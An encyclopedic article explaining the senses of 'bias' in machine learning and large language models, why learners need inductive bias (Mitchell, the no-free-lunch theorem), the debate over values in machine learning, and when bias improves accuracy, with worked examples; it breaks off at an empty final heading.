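# Harmful and Reliability-Enhancing Bias in Machine Learning and Large Language Models

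## What does "bias" mean in machine learning?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam. Bias is a systematic tendency of such a program to favour some outputs over others. The program leans the same way in case after case, which distinguishes bias from noise, where mistakes vary in direction.

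In everyday English, "bias" is usually a criticism. *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word to the Old French *biais*, meaning a slant, and to the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve as it rolls. Bowls players rely on that curve. In this older sense the word is neutral, and showing that a particular bias is good or bad requires a further argument.

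### Four senses of the word

Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average value over many samples and the true value. An estimator is any procedure that calculates a guess about a population from a sample. A pollster who calls only landlines will probably overstate the average age of voters, and more polls of the same kind will not correct the figure. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written as guidance for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes bias from random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average.

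Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, a program given four points in a row may draw a straight line through them, although infinitely many wavy curves also pass through all four.

Cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning, such as logic or probability theory. Psychologists first described it in people, but language models show it too. In an example from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a model may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two descriptions are equivalent.

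Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats people according to their social group. A translation program has a social bias if it translates "doctor" as masculine even when the sentence refers to the doctor as "she".

Engineers also use "bias" for an adjustable number inside a neural network that helps set a threshold. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, warn lawyers not to confuse this number with the biases that people argue about.

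A single system can have all four. Suppose a company trains a model to score job applications from 0 to 100, using ten years of its own applications and the ratings managers later gave the people they hired. The engineers choose a model that adds up points for each feature of an application, so the tenth year of experience adds as many points as the first. Other rules would have fitted the records just as well, so their choice is an inductive bias, which is not a problem in itself.

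The company has ratings only for people it hired, which Fazelpour and Danks (2021) discuss in *Algorithmic bias* as the "selective labels" problem. If managers hired applicants without a degree only when they were outstanding, the model will overestimate how well such applicants do on average. This is a statistical bias, because ten more years of records gathered in the same way would lead to the same overestimate. The part of the system that reads covering letters shows a cognitive bias when it gives more points to a candidate who "kept 90% of clients" than to one who "lost 10% of clients". If the managers rated women lower than men for the same work, the model will tend to reproduce this social bias by scoring women lower wherever an application reveals the candidate's sex, openly or through a proxy (a seemingly innocent feature that carries the same information, such as membership of a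 women's hockey club).

A model can be statistically biased without being socially biased, and vice versa. If a fault adds five points to every accurate score, the model becomes statistically biased, but it still ranks the candidates in the same order and puts no group at a disadvantage. Suppose instead that the model's predicted ratings match, on average, the ratings that managers would give to men and to women. If the managers underrate women, the model is statistically unbiased as a predictor of ratings but socially biased against women. Testing its accuracy against the managers' ratings would not reveal the problem, because those ratings contain the same bias.

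### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The first stage of building one is pretraining. Developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. A neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, then repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. After each poor prediction, the training procedure adjusts the connections to make the right continuation more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a "base model". The choice of texts, the filters, and the patterns in the writing all introduce tendencies. For example, if "nurse" mostly occurs near "she", the network will learn to associate the two. *Inference-Time Reasoning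 Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a psychological account in which people's implicit bias arises from automatically tracking which concepts occur together.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on a checkable result, such as the answer to a sum, or on the preferences of human raters. Raters' comparisons are commonly used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers in their place. The reward may also depend on written values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models and explained that Claude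 itself uses the document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. Post-training can also introduce tendencies. Raters reward long answers and answers that agree with the user, according to studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and training can greatly magnify a slight preference for length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

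Evidence indicates that pretraining contributes a large share of a model's bias. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases in every resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Reward models also carry traces of pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer built from different base models, Gemma and Llama, and trained on the same preference data. Among one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

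Post-training nevertheless adds many biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Olmo 3 a set of 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They counted the model as biased on a request if more than 65% of 30 samples gave the same answer. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.5% at the end of post-training. Most of the new biases disappeared when the researchers placed the same question in an everyday setting, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Biases that survived this change rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of requests. Such experiments require access to a model's intermediate versions or its training data, so they concern small open models, and the proportions may well differ in large commercial ones.

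### Reliability, and three verdicts on a bias

Reliability is how often a system's outputs are correct across the range of cases people use it for. In an example from Emory and Grossman, a program that predicts the outcome of lawsuits may do well in the jurisdictions whose cases it learned from but badly in others, where the precedents and judges differ.

A bias is harmful if it misleads users or wrongs the people it affects. It is reliability-enhancing if it makes a system more accurate on the cases it will meet than it would be without the bias. Autocorrect's bias towards common spellings is a clear example of the second kind. Emory and Grossman observe that without it, a program would treat "teh" as just as valid as "the". Some biases are neither harmful nor reliability-enhancing. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 named the Monarch in all 30 samples when asked for a random butterfly,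 which does not seem to harm anyone or improve accuracy.

The same bias can improve accuracy and cause harm. An autocorrect program that favours common words might make fewer mistakes overall than it would without that preference, but keep changing an unusual surname into an ordinary noun. The remaining mistakes would then affect the same few people every day. Reliability is an average, so it does not show who is affected by the errors.

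The mechanism behind a bias also doesn't determine whether the bias is harmful. Emory and Grossman imagine two identical dice, both weighted to land on six. A gambler cheats players by secretly using one of them when they expect a fair die. A class of pupils makes the other for an exercise in which the teacher has promised a higher grade for more sixes and allowed any method, so the pupils aren't cheating anyone.

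Even a difference in treatment between social groups can be benign. Ghosh and Wilson describe a hypothetical model that prioritizes older adults and young children for flu vaccines. The model has an age bias, but if those groups face more danger from flu, a model that ignored age would serve them worse.

### Which standard?

Much of the research on bias leaves the meaning of the word open. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and language models, drawn from ten years of work at four leading venues, and found that 155 of them gave no working definition. Of those 155, 61 offered examples of biased behaviour in place of a definition and 94 offered only a mathematical measure. (The reviewers had screened out studies of biases unrelated to human identity, so the count describes research on social bias and not machine learning as a whole.)

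A formula may define bias more exactly than most sentences do, but it gives no reason why the quantity it measures should be zero. One measure that Ghosh and Wilson quote compares the number of images of each gender that a search returns, and treats the difference as gender bias. Using it on a search for nurses assumes that the right result is half women and half men, rather than the actual proportions in the profession. There may be good reasons for that choice, but they are not part of the formula.

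Official definitions also differ. The International Organization for Standardization has defined bias both as the degree to which a reference value departs from the truth (cited by Schwartz and colleagues) and as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups (cited by Emory and Grossman). A badly calibrated thermometer is biased under the first definition, and any program that sorts apples from pears is biased under the second.

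In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) suggest defining bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. Calling something biased therefore conveys little unless the speaker names the standard. In the US figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. Whether either also deviates from a moral standard depends on what a just distribution of jobs would be and how the present one came about. The standard can also change with where a model is used. Fazelpour and Danks note that a model that predicts students' success may be unbiased at one university and biased at another, even if its code is the same.

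Danks and London also distinguish five sources of bias. The training data may be unrepresentative, as when a self-driving car meant for the whole United States is trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. The algorithm may use information it should not, or omit information that is statistically relevant; they call this "focus" bias. The processing method may itself be biased, often deliberately, because a statistically biased estimator can be the better choice for a small sample if its estimates vary less between samples. People may use a system in a setting it was not built for, such as an American self-driving car on British roads. They may also misinterpret its output, for example by reading a score for similarity to past offenders as the probability that someone is committing an offence now.

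The proposed definition excludes very little, because almost anything deviates from some standard. The dispute therefore moves to the choice of standard, on which philosophers such as Thomas Kelly and Gabbrielle Johnson have since offered fuller theories. But the definition does make conflicts between standards explicit. When the law forbids the use of a variable that helps predict the outcome, a model must either break the legal standard by using the variable or fall short of the statistical standard by omitting it, so no model is unbiased by both.

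Danks and London also describe a case that they decline to settle. In it, gender is correlated with a trait that is relevant to job performance and morally acceptable for an employer to consider, but hard to measure. A model that used gender only as evidence of this trait would be estimating something the employer may legitimately consider, but it would still be judging applicants by their gender.

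## Why does every learning system need some bias?

The engineers in the hiring example chose a model that adds up points, although other rules fitted their records just as well. They could have chosen a different inductive bias, but they needed one. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the classic argument for this in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), where "bias" means inductive bias.

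### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Suppose a program has to learn which bowls of oatmeal are tasty, an example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule classifies each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Assume that one of them is true. An unbiased program starts with all 256 and ranks none above the others.

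It then receives five labelled examples. Three hot bowls are tasty: one bright and smelly, one bright and odourless, and one dull and odourless. Two cold bowls are not tasty: one bright and odourless, and one dull and smelly. The program discards every rule that mislabels any of them. A surviving rule must match the five examples but can label each of the other three kinds of bowl as tasty or not tasty, so 2^3 = 8 rules survive.

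| Unseen bowl | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, dull, smelly | tasty | tasty | tasty | tasty | not | not | not | not |
| Cold, bright, smelly | tasty | tasty | not | not | tasty | tasty | not | not |
| Cold, dull, odourless | tasty | not | tasty | not | tasty | not | tasty | not |

For each unseen bowl, four of the surviving rules predict "tasty" and four predict "not tasty". Any other five examples would have produced the same tie. If a rule fits the examples, reversing its verdict on one unseen bowl, as when rule A becomes rule E, gives another rule that fits them, because none of the examples was a bowl of that kind. The surviving rules therefore form pairs that differ on that bowl, and an unbiased program has no reason to prefer either verdict. More examples shorten the list of rules but leave a tie on every bowl still unseen. After seven kinds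 of bowl, two rules remain, and they give opposite verdicts on the eighth. The program can only repeat verdicts it has already received.

The problem is worse in real tasks. A spam filter that checks whether each of 30 words appears in a message must handle more than a billion possible combinations. A million labelled messages would cover less than 0.1% of them, and an unbiased filter would have no basis for classifying the rest.

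A bias breaks the tie. Suppose the program considers only rules that depend on a single feature, plus "always tasty" and "never tasty". The five examples then eliminate every rule except "hot bowls are tasty" (rule D), so the program can predict all three unseen bowls. A more cautious program might treat every unfamiliar kind of bowl as not tasty (rule H). The two programs disagree about the hot, dull, smelly bowl, and the examples can't settle which is right because both programs fit all five. Mitchell's argument therefore proves that a learner needs some bias, but not which one it should have.

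### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a result that seems to make every bias as good as every other. Whatever a program predicts for the three unseen bowls, one of the eight surviving rules would make all three predictions correct, three rules would make two correct, three would make one correct, and one would make none correct. If all eight rules count equally, the program is wrong half the time on average. This is true of the "hot bowls" program, the cautious one, and even a program that predicts the opposite of whatever the examples suggest.

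The general theorem concerns tasks with two possible labels. For any sample that does not cover every input, every learner has an average error of 1/2 on the inputs outside the sample, where the average is taken over all possible target functions (true rules), weighted equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the theorem also extends to noisy tasks, in which the same input can have different labels on different occasions.

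Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, engineers hold back part of their data, train several models on the rest and keep the model that does best on the held-back part. On Wolpert's view, this is no more justified than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the model that does worst.

That conclusion depends on weighting all target functions equally. If they are all equally probable, the label of each unseen input is a fair coin toss, independent of the labels the learner has seen. Someone who had tasted a thousand kinds of hot oatmeal and found them all delicious would still have to give the next kind a 50% chance of being delicious. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a uniform average therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly under that assumption.

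Wolpert had anticipated the objection and replied that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them, and that for every set of weights that favours one algorithm, another set favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights are an assumption too, so Wolpert has to justify them. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to all possible learning situations. Wolpert's claim was about what one can prove without assuming anything about the target. He never held that algorithms do equally well in practice.

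A weaker result holds without any averaging. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In one textbook version, if the sample covers no more than half of the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a target on which its expected error is at least 25%, while some other learner would make no errors. So there is no universal learner, but it doesn't follow that all learners are equally good at the tasks people give them.

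There is also direct evidence that those tasks are nothing like a uniform draw. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures a dataset's structure by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million coin tosses usually has to list them. The chance that a program can shorten a random string of bits by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. Yet the researchers used trained neural networks to greatly compress the labels of real tables and photographs on most of the datasets, even after counting the space the network itself takes up.

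Networks built for computer vision still generalised when given tables of airline delays and advertising clicks rearranged as images, even though the tables had no spatial structure. This suggests that quite different subjects share enough structure for one bias to serve many of them.

This explains why some learners have done better than others, but it does not prove that they will continue to do so. Expecting future data to be compressible because past data were is generalising from examples, and David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that past success cannot justify such generalisation without circular reasoning. The available datasets are also not a random sample, since people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. There is a strong empirical case for assuming that the world has structure, but the assumption has not been proved mathematically.

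### Is an unbiased learner just guessing?

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, reach a conclusion close to Mitchell's by treating learning as a search. The learner searches a space of possible rules for one in a target set, such as the rules that are accurate enough to use. If the target set makes up a fraction p of the space, a random guess succeeds with probability p. They define bias as the learner's average probability of success minus p, and prove that a learner with zero bias does no better than random guessing.

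By definition, success equals p plus bias, so proving that success equals p when bias is zero adds little. The framework is more useful for showing how bad guessing is. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, which can be labelled in 2^100 ways, and 2^10 of these labellings are good enough. A learner with no bias towards them has a probability of at most 2^−89 of receiving a dataset that gives it at least an even chance of success.

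Montañez and colleagues also define "bias" more broadly than Mitchell does. In the oatmeal case, a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the true rule. A program that discards the rules the five examples contradict and guesses among the remaining eight has a 1 in 8 chance. This program has no inductive bias and no basis for predicting an unseen bowl, but by their definition its bias is 1/8 − 1/256, simply because it stores its examples. Mitchell's argument is therefore the better reason for thinking that generalisation in particular requires an inductive bias.

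In the same framework, a given learner's biases towards all target sets of the same size add up to zero for a given source of data, so an advantage on some targets always comes with a disadvantage on others. A later paper by Montañez, Bashir and Lauw, *Trading Bias for Expressivity in Artificial Learning*, points out that a learner strongly disposed against racially prejudiced rules is more biased, in this sense, than one indifferent to them. Engineers who remove a harmful social bias from a system have not made it unbiased in the technical sense, and they should not try to.

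### What learning theory can justify

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how one learning method can be better than another even though no bias is best everywhere. Many standard methods, they argue, take two inputs, data and a model, which here means the set of rules the method may choose from. The inductive bias lies in the model. A Bayesian method, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, likewise needs a prior (the probability of each claim before the evidence comes in) and can't produce a result without one. We can ask whether such a method makes good use of the model it receives, and there are proofs that address this question, but it makes little sense to ask whether the method works well in itself.

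The simplest method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Suppose it chooses among N rules using n examples drawn independently from the same source as future cases. Then the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best available rule by at most √(ln N / (2n)).

For the 30-word spam filter, there are 62 rules that depend on at most one word. With 1,000 messages, the error rate of the rule the filter chooses will on average be no more than about 4.5 percentage points above that of the best of the 62. If the filter may choose from every possible rule, N is 2 to the power of about a billion. Even with a million messages, the formula gives a limit of roughly 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The formula thus quantifies Mitchell's point, since the same number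 of examples gives a stronger guarantee when the learner considers fewer rules.

A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes will approach the worst of the 62 instead. A similar proof exists for a simple form of cross-validation, so the claim that it is no better than its opposite fails once engineers have chosen which models to compare. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because if labels were coin tosses, all 62 rules would almost certainly be wrong about half the time, and coming close to the best of them would not help.

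The guarantee fails if the source of the data changes, as when spammers adopt new wording. It is also relative to the set of rules the filter can learn, which someone still has to choose. If each rule checks for a single word, and no single word is a good sign of spam, the filter will be poor.

### Do social values fill the gap?

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar choice. Scientific evidence underdetermines theory, in that several incompatible theories fit the same observations, so scientists need further grounds for preferring one. According to the "value-free ideal", these grounds should be epistemic, meaning connected with truth and knowledge, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with other theories. The ideal excludes social, ethical and political values from the inference.

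The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* argues that machine learning cannot be free of values. Few people dispute that values influence which systems companies build and what data they collect. Johnson claims that values also enter the inference itself, and would do so even if the engineer were superhuman and had no personal interests. In other work, she defines biases by their role in getting from limited evidence to a conclusion.

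Johnson's *justification argument* adapts the work of the feminist philosopher Helen Longino. Suppose the accepted theories in some field have ignored women. A scientist who wants new theories to be consistent with the old ones will tend to keep ignoring women, while another may value novelty as a way to break with that history. Each needs a reason for the preference, and Johnson holds that social values supply it in both cases. An engineer who chooses a simple model over a flexible one also needs a reason. Citing the program's purpose and the setting in which people will use it brings in social considerations, while citing other epistemic values means that those values must be defended too.

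Sterkenburg replies in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft of December 2025, that an engineer can often give a different kind of answer, a fact about the subject. His example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it so that a detector for a small feature, such as a stroke, would apply the same test all over the image, and so that slight shifts and distortions would matter little. This strong inductive bias came from the belief that a stroke is the same wherever it appears. The designers also kept the number of adjustable parameters low, citing the theory that connects a smaller range of possible rules with better generalisation. Simplicity here is a condition for an accuracy guarantee, so nobody needs to value it for its own sake.

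Johnson could ask what justifies beliefs about shapes. Eventually the reasons run out, as Hume argued they do for all reasoning from past to future. But Sterkenburg observes that social values would not help here, because if they could justify those beliefs, they would have solved Hume's problem. Johnson remarks in a footnote that the decisive step would be to show that non-epistemic values alone can end the regress of reasons. She suggests that the decision to stop asking for reasons must be a practical one. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes designers have to make such a decision.

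The justification argument is right that data do not select a bias and that choosing one requires a reason beyond the data. It also concludes that this reason must eventually be social or political. That is true when a system's purpose decides between models that are equally plausible as descriptions of the world, but not in general.

Another philosopher, Dotan, has tried to derive Johnson's conclusion directly from the no-free-lunch theorem. Dotan argues that accuracy cannot favour any hypothesis without further assumptions. Other epistemic virtues would need accuracy to justify them, so non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to guide the choice. Sterkenburg objects that Dotan's strongest premise, that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, depends on the uniform average. The weaker premise, that some assumption is necessary, is true, but that assumption could be factual,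 like LeCun's.

### The sleeping-drug case

Johnson's *constitutive argument* is about what an epistemic value amounts to in a particular society. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for average differences in their metabolism. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should. Many women who took the drug at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to affect their driving.

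In Johnson's interpretation, the researchers assumed one kind of body because they favoured simplicity, and that body was male because their society treats men as the standard human being. In a society that treated women as the standard, the same preference for simplicity would have led to a female body. She concludes that values like simplicity take on the social values of their surroundings, so they can't be strictly separated from social values.

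The case shows that a preference for simplicity can introduce an unnoticed social assumption, but it is weaker evidence that the two are inseparable. The single dose was also a mistake by epistemic standards, because it rested on a wrong assumption about women's metabolism, and research on women exposed the error. Researchers can test whether a dose is right for women without first agreeing on how much women's safety matters, although indifference to it might explain why the check took 20 years.

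Learning theory gives little reason to prefer a single dose for everyone, though. The guarantee is stronger for small sets of rules, but a set can be small and still allow different doses for different groups. Suppose a program picks from ten possible doses. It has ten rules to choose from if it must give everyone the same dose, and 100 if it can give men and women different doses. With 1,000 patients, the limit on its expected shortfall from the best available rule rises only from about 3.4 to 4.8 percentage points. That is a small increase to accept if the best single dose is badly wrong for half the population. Whether the designers accept it depends on what they believe about the two groups, and on whether they considered that the groups might need different doses.

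Sterkenburg agrees that putting epistemic reasons into practice always involves judgements of other kinds, and he does not defend the value-free ideal. LeCun's team took their digits from mail at the post office in Buffalo, New York, and had to judge that these were representative enough. They trained the network to reduce its squared error, not its number of mistakes, because the training method needs a measure that changes smoothly. Other choices, such as the network's starting values, also had no single best answer.

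However, many of these judgements are about convenience, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in Johnson's sense. He therefore grants outright only a narrower claim than her conclusion. But he adds that decisions at different stages of a project affect each other, so social considerations plausibly influence the design of the learning algorithm as well.

### Inductive risk

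The remaining argument applies to bias from any source. Any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence may be wrong, and "inductive risk" is the risk of accepting a wrong one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse. Heather Douglas later added that scientists' authority increases the damage their mistakes can do. Johnson applies the argument to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 70% may be tolerable if the program switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy.

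Suppose the program estimates a probability q that a shape is a person. The car should brake when q times the harm of hitting someone is greater than (1 − q) times the harm of a needless stop. If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever q is above 0.1%. For the office lights, if leaving someone in the dark is about as bad as lighting an empty room, the threshold is about 50%. More data can improve the estimate of q, but the relative harm of the two errors is a value judgement that has to come from elsewhere.

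The standard defence, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. The makers of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend, could say the same, since judges make the decisions. Rudner argued that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which may also be wrong. Defenders of the ideal respond that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to an ideal reasoner who only holds the right degrees of confidence, but she replies that most systems classify cases or trigger actions, and that risk scores influence judges whatever their makers intend.

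This is the strongest of Johnson's arguments, and it succeeds for systems that act on their own conclusions. Sterkenburg sets it aside in his reply and notes that philosophers generally regard it as the best argument of its kind. It also applies to training when engineers use a loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes, to make some errors count more than others. But the argument is still limited, because a value judgement about when to brake is not evidence of a value judgement in the estimate of q. Two engineers may agree that a shape has a 1% chance of being a pedestrian and disagree about whether the car should stop for it.

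## When does a bias make predictions more accurate?

An estimate can be wrong because the method tends to err in one direction, or because it is too sensitive to the particular sample. Statistical bias measures the first problem, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. A method that favours certain answers often varies less between samples, which can reduce the total error by more than the bias adds.

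### Splitting the error in two

Let T be an estimate, θ the true value, and m the average of T over all samples of the same size. The bias is m − θ. The error in any one sample has two parts:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(T − θ)² = (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Now average over all samples. The first term on the right becomes the variance. The last term is the same in every sample and equals the bias squared. The middle term disappears, because m − θ is constant and T − m averages zero. Therefore

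mean squared error = bias² + variance

The error in predicting a new observation has a third term, irreducible noise, which comes from random variation in the observation itself and cannot be removed by any method.

Suppose a trial estimates how many days a drug takes off an illness, and the true answer is 2. The average result across the patients is an unbiased estimate with a variance of 4, so its mean squared error is also 4. A statistician who thinks most drugs do little halves this estimate. Over repeated trials, the halved estimate would average 1, so its bias is −1. Halving an estimate divides its variance by four, so the variance falls to 1. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is now 1 + 1 = 2, half the original error.

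If the drug really saves 10 days, the halved estimates average 5. Their bias is −5 and their mean squared error is 25 + 1 = 26, compared with 4 without halving. The same leaning towards small effects therefore reduces the error if the true effect is smaller than about 3.5 days and increases it if the effect is larger. The trial can't settle in advance whether the effect is above or below that threshold, so the statistician has to rely on some belief about drugs in general, as we would expect from Mitchell's argument.

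A bias that improves reliability overall can still do badly in particular cases, as autocorrect does with unusual surnames. If 19 of 20 drugs save 2 days and one saves 10, halving every measured result could lower the average squared error from 4 to 3.2, which makes it a reliability-enhancing bias. But the squared error for the best drug would rise from 4 to 26, and patients may never receive that drug.

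Waters and Honenberger's *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) reviews when biases in AI are acceptable and makes two qualifications. One is that the choice of bias matters enormously, because a bias can reduce variance and still add more error than it removes. Halving a result is the same as averaging it with a guess of 0 days. If the statistician averaged it with a guess of 12 days instead, the variance would again fall to 1, but for a drug that saves 2 days the bias would be +5 and the error 26.

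Waters and Honenberger also point out that the bias is valuable only because it reduces variance, so a model low in both would generally be better still. A trial with four times as many patients has a variance of 1 and no bias, so its error is 1. Halving its results would raise the error to 1.25. They therefore advise researchers who adopt a high-bias model to find out why it works and to keep looking for one with less bias and no more variance.

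### Simple rules and scarce data

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that this trade-off explains why people often do well with simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. As a first example, they fitted polynomial curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. A polynomial's degree limits how many times it can bend. Curves of higher degree matched the sample more closely, but curves of degree 4 predicted temperatures outside the sample better than simpler or more flexible curves did.

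Measuring bias and variance separately requires knowing the true curve, so the experiment used an imaginary place whose temperatures follow a degree-3 polynomial with added noise. A degree-2 polynomial can't match that curve, so it stays biased no matter how many samples one averages over. A degree-10 polynomial can match it and is unbiased, but it made worse predictions than the degree-2 polynomial because it also fit the noise in each sample.

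The heuristics they defend ignore information in a similar way. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* illustrates two of them with the task of predicting whether England or Germany will win a football match from cues such as league position, recent goals and home advantage. "Tallying" counts how many cues favour each team, weighting them equally. "Take-the-best" ranks the cues by how well each has predicted results, then goes with the first one on which the teams differ and ignores the rest.

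Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared both heuristics with multiple regression, a standard method that calculates the best weight for every cue. They used 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They trained each method on one part of the data and tested its predictions on the rest.

| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
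|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression did best on the data it was fitted to and worst on new data. With few examples, its weights depend heavily on which ones happen to be in the sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a similar result for investment. A study of seven investment problems compared 14 optimising models with a rule that splits the money equally between all available funds. The models estimated the best split from ten years of stock data, while the equal split used no data. The equal split ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another. None of the models consistently earned more than it did.

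In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best, which ignores the way cues depend on one another, with a version that allows for it. Take-the-best won in one artificial environment and lost in another. Both results came from differences in variance, and statistical bias played almost no part. This suggests a more exact description than the paper's subtitle, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences". Ignoring the connections between cues is an inductive bias that can make a rule more stable without making its average prediction any worse, though it did not do so in the environment where take-the-best lost.

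Gigerenzer and Brighton expect simple heuristics to predict more accurately than flexible methods mainly when observations are few or noisy, because variance then causes most of the error. Their results do not show that a heuristic would beat a flexible method trained on millions of clean examples.

### Why don't large neural networks overfit?

As models grow, their error on new cases often falls, then rises, and then falls again once the model is very large, a pattern researchers call "double descent". The classical account predicts the rise but not the second fall. A curve of degree 10 has 11 adjustable numbers, while a modern neural network may have far more adjustable numbers than training examples and can memorise even random labels. By the classical account, such a network should have enormous variance and predict badly.

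Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of deep neural networks largely to a bias towards simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They tested this explanation on a larger version of the oatmeal problem, with seven yes-or-no features instead of three. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and 2^128 functions that assign a yes or no to each input. They trained networks on 64 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them, then tested the networks on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit all the training examples. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test.

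Mingard and colleagues found that even untrained networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. They set a network's connections to random values 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed, much as Goldblum and colleagues did for datasets.

The strength of the bias toward simple functions matters because complex functions are far more numerous. Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In an ordinary network, it also roughly halves the probability of each one, so the network is about as likely to find a function at one level of complexity as at another. If each function's probability instead halved only once for every two bits, functions of 100 bits would together be about 33 million times as probable as functions of 50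 bits. The network would almost always find a complicated rule, even though any particular simple rule would still be more probable than any particular complicated one.

To check that the simplicity bias was responsible for good predictions, the researchers weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting connection strengths from a wider range of values. The networks learned the training examples perfectly with either the original or the weaker bias. But those with the weaker bias usually settled on functions more complex than the true one, and made many more mistakes when the true function was simple. When the true function was very complex, both did badly. Networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also made worse predictions as the bias weakened.

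This is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and accuracy, because the researchers changed the bias and observed the effect. The bias helps only with some targets, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. However, the networks were small and had a basic design. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one network outperforms another. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which arise during training.

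### When the simple rule is the wrong one

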